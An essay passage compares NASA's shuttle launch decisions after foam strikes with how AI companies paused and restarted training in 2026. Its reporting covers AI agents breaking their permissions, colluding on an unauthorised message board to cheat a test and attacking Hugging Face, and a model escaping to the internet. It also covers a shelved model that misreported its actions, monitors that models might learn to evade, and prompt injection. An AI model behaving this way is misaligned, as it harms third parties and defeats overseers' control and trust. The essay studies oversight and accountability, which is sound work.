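- The models predicted more trouble than the flights had shown, and NASA needed more flight data to understand why.
- A hurried redesign might turn out worse than the existing ramps.
- Waiting would crowd the station flights into the last years before the shuttle's retirement in 2010, which would create more schedule pressure later.
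- Debris from the tank could not stop Discovery from reaching orbit. If it damaged the heat shield, the crew could wait at the station for repair or rescue.

The flight record was weaker evidence than Griffin suggested. Suppose "probable" means an even chance of at least one disaster in 100 flights. The risk p on each flight then satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.5,

so p is about 0.7 percent, or 1 in 145. At that rate, the chance of completing 114 flights without such a disaster is still 45 percent. A clean record is almost as likely as not, so it says little about whether the engineers were right. The chance of a disaster over the 17 or so flights that NASA still planned would be about 11 percent. Griffin was right that this is well short of probable, but it is a large risk to leave in place for the rest of the programme. He and Hale wanted to take it for only a few flights, which makes the argument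 much stronger, provided the redesign arrives.

Griffin's argument about schedule pressure is harder to judge. He was right that a delay could make later decisions worse, and O'Keefe had reasoned similarly when he cancelled the Hubble mission. But the Columbia board had warned NASA about letting the station's schedule influence its safety decisions, and here the schedule was openly one of the reasons for launching. Griffin fairly described the safety chief and the chief engineer as "not paid to worry about schedule risk", but that is also a good reason to listen to them.

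In a joint statement that NASA (2006) released two days after the review, O'Connor and Scolese said that they wanted the ramps redesigned before the flight but did not think the foam threatened the crew's safe return, because the crew could stay on the station. The station could support a stranded crew for about 82 days, and Atlantis could launch to fetch them 41 days after NASA called for it. O'Connor therefore judged the risk to the crew acceptable but not the risk to the shuttle.

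That distinction depended on a rescue, and Pastorek's objection applied to the rescue because Atlantis would have flown with the same ramps. O'Connor agreed that sending Atlantis would be a tough call. He expected people to think harder in an emergency, and he expected NASA to be able to justify a second launch more easily if the foam had behaved as the engineers predicted. His reasoning was plausible, but it was the weakest part of the case for calling the crew safe.

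A Hubble crew would not have had the station as a refuge. Griffin said in June that without it he "would have to think harder" about sending a crew. Damage that a crew could survive at the station, losing only the shuttle, could kill all seven people at Hubble unless a rescue reached them in time. NASA's two most senior objectors had accepted STS-121 because of the station, so NASA could not treat their agreement in 2006 as a precedent for Hubble.

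### What the two objections achieved

The votes did not stop Discovery from flying, but they ensured that Griffin, rather than a committee, accepted the risk in his own name and explained it to reporters the same day. Anyone can now check his explanations against what happened later. In this respect, NASA documented an ordinary station flight better than it documented the Hubble cancellation.

The votes also put on record that NASA still had to redesign the part. Before the review, Hale had set up a team to choose between three designs, and he hoped to start fitting one to the tanks that autumn. It is therefore unclear whether the votes sped up the work. But a manager who wanted to drop the redesign later would have had to explain why the two officials' objection no longer mattered.

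Still, the form of the dissent was odd. The two men seemed to have both recommended against the flight and approved it, and one reporter asked Griffin for an explanation that a next-door neighbour could follow. Griffin answered that if NASA flew only when everybody agreed, it would not need an administrator. He was right that unanimity is too much to ask, but an organisation can still let certain people block a launch on certain grounds. For example, the safety chief might be able to veto a launch when the risk to the crew is unacceptable.

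O'Connor drew his line there, and said that by the end of the meeting everyone in the room seemed to agree that the flight had not crossed it. The case therefore shows that NASA could hear an objection to risking a shuttle and fly anyway, but not what Griffin would have done if O'Connor had thought the crew was in too much danger.

An appeal was not much of a safeguard either, because Griffin, the most senior person at NASA, was already in the room and the objectors had nobody above him at the agency to appeal to. His presence did let them put their case directly to him, which saved time and avoided the risk that their argument would be lost as it was passed up. Hale and the launch director, Mike Leinbach, both said that people spoke far more freely than they had before Columbia, so Griffin's presence does not seem to have stopped people from speaking up.

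On 26 June, five days before the planned launch, Charlie Camarda told colleagues that he had been forced out as head of engineering at the Johnson Space Center. He had praised engineers there for voicing their doubts about the flight, according to the Associated Press story *Shuttle Crew in Florida for Launch* (2006). Camarda gave no specific reason for his removal and NASA would not comment, so it may have had nothing to do with the dissent. Even so, the timing could easily have discouraged engineers with doubts about the next flight from voicing them.

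### The Advisory Panel asks for signatures

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel later complained that NASA did not always treat its decisions this formally. In its annual report for 2014, the panel urged the agency to stop improvising its risk management and to make clear who was accountable. It wanted the responsible official to sign for a risk and record the reasons for accepting it. NASA's current rules require one named person, a written rationale and a signature, which is very close to what the panel asked for.

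However, a signature doesn't settle how much risk is too much. NASA's governance directive quotes the panel's 2009 warning that designing by risk works only if people share an understanding of "sufficiently safe". Otherwise, teams may adopt different limits even if they all fill in the form correctly. The directive also says that NASA wants to increase its "decision velocity" within a proper limit on risk. Faster decisions aren't necessarily worse, but stating assumptions, alternatives and total risk honestly takes time, and a manager in a hurry will be tempted to treat the form as a formality.

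### Artemis II

NASA faced a decision much like the Hubble one when it prepared to send astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II. In May 2024, NASA's inspector general reported that the Orion capsule's heat shield had lost charred material in more than 100 places on the uncrewed Artemis I flight of 2022. That December, NASA announced that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. The agency decided to keep the shield already fitted to the Artemis II capsule and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. An independent review team agreed with NASA about the cause.

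This was better preparation than relying on the safe return of Artemis I, because engineers had looked for a mechanism and outsiders had checked their explanation. But as with Hubble, the review team gave advice and NASA accepted the risk. The distinction between losing the vehicle and losing the crew, which had persuaded O'Connor and Scolese, did not apply here either. A capsule returning from the Moon cannot stop at the space station, so if its heat shield fails, NASA loses both.

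### Starliner

The 2024 crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule is a more worrying case. Starliner took Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station in June for a planned stay of eight to 14 days. Its thrusters had problems in orbit, and NASA kept it at the station while engineers studied them. ARY News' *Boeing Starliner test flight labeled top-level mishap by NASA* reports that the capsule landed without its crew in September, after 93 days, and that the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

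NASA eventually refused to accept the risk of bringing Starliner's crew home in that spacecraft. It could refuse because the crew could wait on the space station, the same fallback Griffin had planned for Discovery's crew.

Although the Starliner mission ended safely, a NASA investigation found failures of hardware, testing, leadership and culture that together "posed unacceptable risks to crew safety", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Report Reveals the Failures That Left Two Astronauts Stranded on the* International Space Station. NASA set up the investigation team in February 2025. The team finished its report that November, and Jared Isaacman, the new administrator, published it in February 2026. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* describes people berating safety engineers and a climate in which managers ignored dissent. Isaacman said the most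 troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

NASA already had a dissent procedure when Starliner flew, and had promised open discussion "with no suppression or retribution" in a governance directive issued six months earlier. In 2006, NASA's most senior safety official could vote no in front of the administrator and explain his vote to the press. The Starliner engineers had the same right on paper, but they were junior to the people they disagreed with, and using it meant standing up to people who were shouting. A written right to object seems to protect mainly senior people, who need it least, unless managers also act as though they want to hear objections.

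NASA also failed at first to class the Starliner flight as a mishap of any kind. An event is a "Type A mishap", the most serious kind, if somebody dies or the damage exceeds $2 million, and Starliner's costs were more than 100 times that limit. ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026) reports that Isaacman blamed the omission on internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule. He applied the Type A label a year and a half after the capsule landed.

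The delay shows a gap in rules that deal mainly with accepting a risk beforehand. Someone also has to decide afterwards whether things went badly enough to need a formal investigation. The managers who accepted the risk have an obvious reason to decide against one, so it would be safer to give that decision to someone else or to set a fixed threshold for investigation that nobody can waive.

Isaacman handled the report more openly. He released it with a four-page letter to NASA's staff, according to The Space Review, and admitted that engineers had not yet found the root cause of the thruster failures. In September 2026, NASA and Boeing set out plans for flying again. Starliner will first make a test flight without a crew (CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck at space station* (2026)), and no astronauts will board it until 2028, after further safety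 redesigns (Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026)). The uncrewed flight lets NASA collect some of the missing evidence before it asks anyone to accept the risk of flying. O'Keefe and Griffin could not test the shuttle this way, because it needed astronauts to fly it.

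## How AI systems have been paused and restarted so far

In August 2026, OpenAI tested new safeguards on small training runs before restarting a large one, a step roughly equivalent to Starliner's uncrewed test flight. But AI companies have no counterpart to NASA's signed forms and readiness reviews, and each has stopped and restarted in its own way. Five questions help compare the cases: what stopped (training, internal use or public release) and what continued, who decided, whether the conditions for restarting were public beforehand, who checked them, and what record exists.

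### Cruise's driverless cars

The clearest case of an outside veto dates from 2023. To run driverless cars in California, a company needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can suspend them. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over.

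On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars in the state with a safety driver. Two days later Cruise chose to stop its driverless cars in the rest of the country too, and in November it took the supervised ones off the road. Waymo, its main competitor, kept carrying passengers because the DMV licenses each company separately.

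California's published regulations listed the grounds for a suspension. The DMV set no end date for Cruise's suspension, but it told the company how to apply for reinstatement and said it would approve an application only when it was satisfied. Cruise therefore knew who would decide and roughly what it had to do, although the DMV kept a lot of discretion.

The DMV's reliance on Cruise for information was a weakness. The DMV said the video Cruise first showed it ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to regulators over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

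Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension. During 2024 the company returned to the roads in other states, first with people driving and then with safety drivers supervising the cars, but it never won back its driverless permits in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The DMV could keep the cars off the road without proving that the next ride would be dangerous, so the burden of proof was on those who wanted to resume, as O'Keefe had wanted. But the case ended without a driverless restart in California, so it provides little evidence of how well the DMV would have judged one.

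### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Officially, the US government has no comparable licence for advanced AI models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from release. They returned 19 days later, on 1 July.

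The department used export controls, laws about what technology a company may supply to foreigners. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. It also notes that OpenAI initially limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The order creates no licence and lets companies choose whether to share their models, which supports the official description. But a company that has watched the government take a competitor's models off the market will find it hard to treat the next request as optional, so Lawfare's description seems right about the government's power. It also makes the system sound more open than it is, because a licensing regulator normally publishes what an applicant has to show. In early November the administration was still refusing to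 release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Secrecy can be justified when the details would help an attacker, but it is harder to justify withholding basic facts, such as which official approves a model's return and what kind of evidence that official needs. Without these facts, outsiders cannot tell whether a model came back because it had become safer or because the government had changed its mind.

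### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on the test. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a limited service fairly quickly, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume.

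A second worry arose in early August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. Astra had played no part in the break-in.

People often speak of "the" August pause, but thezvi counted three, apart from the first emergency stop:

- OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
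- It paused a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs until it could move them to more secure systems.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August.

Smaller training runs continued under tighter controls, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to release new models soon. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the two-week pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. However, after earlier incidents with a model built to work for long periods, OpenAI had already paused the model's use inside the company and turned the failures into tests for it to pass.

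According to Fortune, OpenAI had publicly committed long before, in its Preparedness Framework, to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level so that it could work out further protections. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. But OpenAI did not publish its detailed requirements for isolation and monitoring until 18 August, after the two-week pause had ended. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the framework at that point. Outsiders therefore could not compare the first restart with a detailed standard set in advance.

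The stated reasons for the pause also varied. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably behave as intended. These explanations are compatible, but they imply different tests for restarting. Better security is enough to resume training if weak security is the problem, but not if the problem is the models themselves.

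### The evidence for restarting

OpenAI isolated training jobs more strictly from the internet and from each other, and extended its automatic monitoring, which had not covered every job that used tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity that triggered it. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

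OpenAI's announcement left open what happens to the training run after the monitor catches an agent misbehaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked about this. If OpenAI simply discards that agent's work and carries on, it may end up training models to avoid being caught. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that many details still needed to be worked out.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it had restarted the large run four days earlier. It also rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The evidence included a test, modelled on the July incident, in which a model could attack decoy targets instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests when OpenAI turned its safeguards off, while Astra never tried.

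That is a large improvement, but as with the shuttle's foam ramps, how much a clean record shows depends on the number of tests. After n independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, or 3 percent for 100 tests. At that rate, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would matter when many agents work at once. With 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one misbehaves would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent.

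Agents that communicate are not independent, which may make things worse. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that tests of single agents cannot always predict how a group of them will behave.

OpenAI wrote the requirements, ran the tests and decided the results were good enough. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration that it would delay Astra. Neither of OpenAI's statements on the restarts names the person who approved them, whereas Griffin had to defend to reporters his own decision to accept the foam risk.

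### What METR was allowed to examine

The main outside review came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and had been asking for this kind of review. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour and independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the company's investigation. The researchers would look for the motives behind the behaviour and how training had produced them.

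Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. METR took no payment, though OpenAI covered around $400,000 worth of computing.

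METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, and Greenblatt (2026) summarised its findings in a post with the same title. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most often they were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 percent.

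For a restart, the motive is probably the most useful of these findings. Agents that attack a company to get a better mark may stop if the task or the scoring changes, but agents hostile to people would need a different remedy. Impossible tasks are well known to encourage cheating, and according to a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, METR estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the test's targets could not be beaten by the intended method.

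METR could say little about whether OpenAI was ready to resume. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. METR's seven questions were all about the agents' behaviour in connection with the attack. Almost all its data came from one week, although the agents had been using such message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. METR had no say over the restart. OpenAI resumed its largest run two days after METR reported, though the agreement did not require it to wait.

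The investigators also could not question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access even for its own researchers. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the transcripts, although it had taken part in the incident. In one case, a model analysing the evidence failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed the error and found no sign that it was intentional. With six days to review 1,300 long transcripts, they could hardly have avoided using AI, but a model from another company would have been a better choice if they could have used one.

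Redwood Research explains that OpenAI could remove any information from the report that was not already public. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said so. Some LessWrong commenters still refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could decline to invite METR back. One wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US agency that investigates air crashes. The objection about future access is fair, but the narrow scope was a bigger problem here, because even with complete editorial freedom the three investigators would have had no mandate to examine the new safeguards.

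The Columbia board, by contrast, had months to work, was free to blame NASA's management and set conditions for the next launch.

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day. OpenAI said that METR and Redwood's work had informed its analysis and that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had helped validate its key findings. METR did not see the report beforehand or check its claims. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had since increased its scrutiny of agents' reasoning and tool use. A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objects that the report contains essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words, and none of the employees' reasoning either. The second omission matters more for judging a restart, because readers can learn a good deal about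 what the agents were thinking in July but much less about what the people responsible for them were thinking.

### The second halt

OpenAI stopped again less than a month after restarting its largest training run. An internal research model had briefly gained limited internet access without permission. Most accounts date this to 20 September, although a Reuters story published by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, gives 2 September. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped using them internally with tools. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a digest of a report in The Verge, shows that the halt was public by 27 September.

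On 1 October, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it had published three days earlier, gave early guidelines for the documents it thought companies should prepare before continuing such training. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explained the halt and the restart. Training now took place without internet access, and OpenAI had used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the new barriers, where they found some.

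Reuters reported that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October, the day before the company's explanation. Skilled testers nearly always find something, so these vulnerabilities do not by themselves mean that the restart was premature. But the findings and the explanation both became public three weeks after the restart, too late to help anyone question it beforehand.

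In August, OpenAI had said it was designing its controls so that one compromised job would not by itself give a model access to the internet. It had only begun to put those controls in place, so the September incident may have involved a gap that OpenAI already planned to close. Either way, the August work was not enough, as with NASA's first repair of the shuttle's tank in 2005.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

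On 28 September, during the second halt, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model fell just short on safety. OpenAI was concerned about whether the model stayed within its assigned task and permissions, and whether it accurately told users what it had done. This no-go decision applied to a release and was separate from the halt to training.

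The Science Media Centre collected reactions from academics, who mostly welcomed the decision. Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to do harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI makes such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may leave the cause in place. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield thought governments should set enforceable limits and considered slowing down irrelevant.

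Barez's warning applies to the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was in public use by November. Anybody comparing the two would want to know how GPT-6.1 had failed, by how much, and how GPT-6.2 did on the same tests and on new ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supplied different evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). With safeguards off, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 both broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and the institute said this supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both. That is valuable outside confirmation of what GPT-6.2 can do. But GPT-6.1 was shelved because it might do things nobody had asked for, and a test in which the model is told to break in cannot show whether GPT-6.2 might do the same.

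On 18 November, OpenAI described its approach to risk again in *Managing frontier AI risk*, this time with a section on responding to and disclosing incidents.

### Real costs, and conditions the company judged itself

On a favourable reading, these cases show that AI companies can stop. Although no law required it to, OpenAI delayed its largest training run and withheld a finished model, and it said that its security work had come at "great cost". Before August, it was reasonable to doubt that a leading AI company would slow down at all while its competitors carried on. thezvi, usually a severe critic of OpenAI, wrote that the pauses were not "cheap talk", although outsiders could not verify how much OpenAI had lost by pausing.

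Joshua Saxe, whom thezvi quotes, thought OpenAI had acted out of self-interest, since nobody wants to train models that break out of their containers, sabotage their own usefulness and create legal liability. A selfish pause protects people just as well as any other, but the motive helps predict when a company will pause again. In July and September, the models endangered OpenAI's own systems as well as others. A company has less reason to pause when outsiders bear nearly all the risk and the model is earning money.

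Critics could object that OpenAI set its own conditions and decided for itself when it had met them. The September incident is evidence against leaving those decisions to the company. OpenAI had judged its new requirements good enough to resume its largest run, and within a month one of its models was on the internet without permission. OpenAI was much better placed than any outsider to understand its systems, and an outside body might have taken months over a decision that needed days. One case is not enough to establish that an outside reviewer would have caught the problem, but OpenAI had time to ask one, because the run had been on hold for weeks.

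In addition to authority, an outside reviewer of a restart would need the right to see the evidence and a public standard to apply. The Commerce Department had the power to stop Anthropic but published too little for anyone to judge how it used that power. California's DMV also had power, and it published its rules, but it depended on a company that withheld some of the facts.

The courts may yet examine what METR could not. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, so this one could add a great deal to the record. But California filed the suit almost seven weeks after the last restart, and a court deciding who was at fault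 in July may not consider whether training was safe to resume in October.

| Case | What stopped, and what continued | Who decided | Conditions public beforehand? | Who checked | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | Public driverless service and testing in California; supervised testing could continue | The DMV; Cruise extended the halt itself | Grounds for suspension, yes; return at the DMV's discretion | The DMV, but the driverless permits never came back | Suspension notice, law firm's report, federal case |
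| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Release of both models, for 19 days | Commerce Department | Not in the executive order | The government, by a process it has not explained | Very little on how the government decides |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some advanced training and internal use; smaller runs continued | OpenAI | In general terms; details came after the first restart | OpenAI; METR studied the incident, not the remedies | Company statements and technical report, METR's report |
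| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most capable models | OpenAI | Only early guidelines, three days before | OpenAI; outside findings became public after the restart | Company explanation three weeks after the restart |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release of one model; OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | No precise threshold | OpenAI | A brief account of the reasons |

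## Where shuttle flights and AI deployments are alike and where they differ

OpenAI's restart in August 2026 and NASA's return to flight in 2005 both soon ended in a second halt. Such similarities suggest that an AI company could learn from how NASA stopped and restarted shuttle flights, but a borrowed procedure works only where the conditions it depends on also exist. The two kinds of organisation are alike mainly in how they come to accept a danger, and differ more in what the dangers are and who bears them.

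### How a warning became routine

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds into the launch of STS-112, a piece of foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off Atlantis's tank. It hit one of the boosters and left a dent 3 inches deep. The foam came from the left *bipod ramp*, a wedge of hand-shaped insulation near the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter. Two flights later, foam from the same place on Columbia's tank made the hole in the orbiter's wing.

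NASA's rules required engineers to log such a serious problem as an *in-flight anomaly*, which somebody then had to resolve, or prove harmless to the shuttle, before the next launch. NASA had logged an in-flight anomaly for every earlier loss of foam from the ramp that it knew about. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the specialists who studied launch photographs recommended the same classification after STS-112. A panel chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme's manager, decided against it. The panel instead gave the tank's engineers an "action", which required them to find the cause but did not delay the next launch. Their report was due on 5 December, after the next shuttle's planned launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

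At the readiness review for the next flight, STS-113, the manager of the tank project argued that foam had never been a "safety of flight" issue. He said that more than 100 tanks had flown, with only three known cases of significant foam loss from a bipod ramp. In his slides, he rated the chance of another loss "no higher/no lower than previous flights" and concluded that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk". The board replied that he could just as accurately have called the chance "just as high". Nobody had changed the tank since STS-112, so STS-113 carried the same risk as that flight, which was already too high.

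NASA's safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramps would not lose foam. It had counted only the 61 flights since the previous known loss and treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to fail, although the right one never had. That gave one loss among 122 ramps, or just under 1 percent. The board counted only left ramps on flights with good enough pictures and found seven losses in 72 flights, or about 10 percent.

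Managers had a reason to prefer the lower figure. If STS-113 had slipped beyond early December, the crew it was bringing home would have exceeded the 180-day limit for a stay on the space station, and NASA would have missed its target date for adding a section called Node 2. The label affected what the next group of managers heard, because the rules required a readiness review to discuss open anomalies but not open actions. The review documents for Columbia's last flight did not mention the foam strike.

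The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already named this kind of drift the *normalisation of deviance*. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as the process by which departures from an organisation's safety rules become ingrained through production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. Vaughan developed the idea from the 1986 Challenger accident. Engineers had seen damage to the booster seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan recalls that the Columbia investigators recruited her and that she wrote a chapter of their report. A few days after the Columbia accident, Dittemore had held up a large piece of foam for reporters, doubted that it was the cause, and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan remarks that somebody in his job could have said the same about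 the seals before Challenger.

NASA had once been less comfortable with debris strikes. In December 1988, debris hit Atlantis during the second flight after Challenger, and Mission Control told the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's arm. Atlantis landed with 707 dents and a missing tile, and its commander thought that only a thick aluminium plate that happened to lie under the gap had prevented a burn-through. Fourteen years later, debris struck Columbia at the same point in its flight, and the managers who learned of it did not ask for an inspection.

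### The same drift in AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) that AI companies are prone to the same failure, even when everyone in them is competent and well-meaning. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. Each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release, and the companies write and enforce most of their own safety rules. A company could therefore complete all its safety processes and still drift into danger, just as NASA's managers broke no rule when they chose an "action" for STS-112.

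Barkett and colleagues admit that this evidence does not prove their case, because a company that revises its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. They propose distinguishing the two by checking whether revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves. The results so far are mixed. OpenAI's clause about matching less careful rivals and Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause both concern competition, but OpenAI tightened the isolation of its training jobs in response to its models' behavior.

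Smaller warnings are easier to ignore. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an AI system that reads it may obey them. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, wondered whether anybody would care about this weakness before it caused a spectacular loss. He was discussing an essay by Johann Rehberger, who wrote that companies treat the output of AI models "as if they were reliable, predictable, and safe". The parallel with the shuttle's foam is close, because engineers know about the fault, it has usually done little harm, and companies keep shipping the product.

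AI companies have one advantage over NASA in 2002, which is that many of their staff have read about Challenger and some work full-time on how their own systems might fail. That should help, although NASA's managers also knew about Challenger.

### People who never agreed to the risk

The astronauts who flew to Hubble had volunteered and knew that a shuttle could kill them, but most people an AI failure might harm have not agreed to that risk. The pedestrian dragged by the Cruise car in San Francisco was not a passenger, and Hugging Face had not agreed to let OpenAI's agents attack it.

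But shuttles also endangered people who had not volunteered. Columbia's planned route home passed over Sacramento and Albuquerque, and its wreckage fell on a part of the country with about 85 inhabitants per square mile. Nobody on the ground was hurt. *A Look Ahead* (2003), the closing part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, disputes the claim by many people that this was a miracle. A study the board had commissioned found that no serious injuries was the most likely result, although there had been a 9 to 24 percent chance of at least one. If a shuttle broke up in the same way over Houston, there would most likely be one or two casualties. The board could find no documented attempt by NASA to assess this danger before the accident.

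NASA began to study the risk to people on the ground after the Columbia accident. In *Space Shuttle Servicing of Hubble* (2005), a chapter of the National Research Council's report on the telescope, the committee expected that NASA could choose landing sites and approach routes that would make a Hubble flight about as risky for the public as a flight to the space station. This was another judgement about added risk made without asking the people under either route.

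Not everyone who worked on the shuttle had knowingly accepted its dangers, either. In March 1981, less than a month before the first launch, workers entered a compartment at the back of Columbia without knowing that it was full of nitrogen, so they could not have consented to that danger. Three died and two were injured, according to Johnson's *Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (2012).

The shuttle also imposed risks on people who had not consented, but its crew bore nearly all the danger. The people who run an AI company are in no more danger from its models than everybody else. NASA's step of getting consent from the people at risk is therefore weaker when applied to AI, and an argument that carried weight in the Hubble debate no longer applies. Grunsfeld could say that the telescope was worth risking his life for, but an AI executive who said the same about a new model would mostly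 be talking about other people's lives.

When people can't consent to a risk, a regulator can limit it. Commanders of US launch sites had agreed that launches should expose a member of the public to no more than a one-in-a-million chance of death. That limit works tolerably well when few people are exposed. For a system with a billion users, the same chance per person would mean an average of 1,000 deaths. The limit also doesn't distinguish between 1,000 accidents that each kill one person and a one-in-a-million chance of killing all billion users at once. A limit for AI would therefore have to cover the total harm as well as the risk to each person.

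### How much anyone can measure

Engineers estimated how often each shuttle component would fail, worked out which combinations of failures would destroy the vehicle, and added up the chances. Nobody can do this for a large AI model, because it has no list of components with known failure rates. So it seems that an AI company cannot state the residual risk of a deployment the way NASA could for a flight.

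NASA's record of estimating such risks is much worse than this suggests. In 2011, collectSPACE reported that when the shuttle began flying, managers put the chance of losing one at 1 in 100,000 per flight and engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA's safety analysts had just recalculated the risk using 30 years of experience. They put it at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger. The astronauts on those flights had consented to a danger that their managers had understated by a factor of about 10,000.

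The recalculated figures are estimates too. If they are right, the chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely was

(8/9)⁹ × (9/10)¹⁵ ≈ 0.07,

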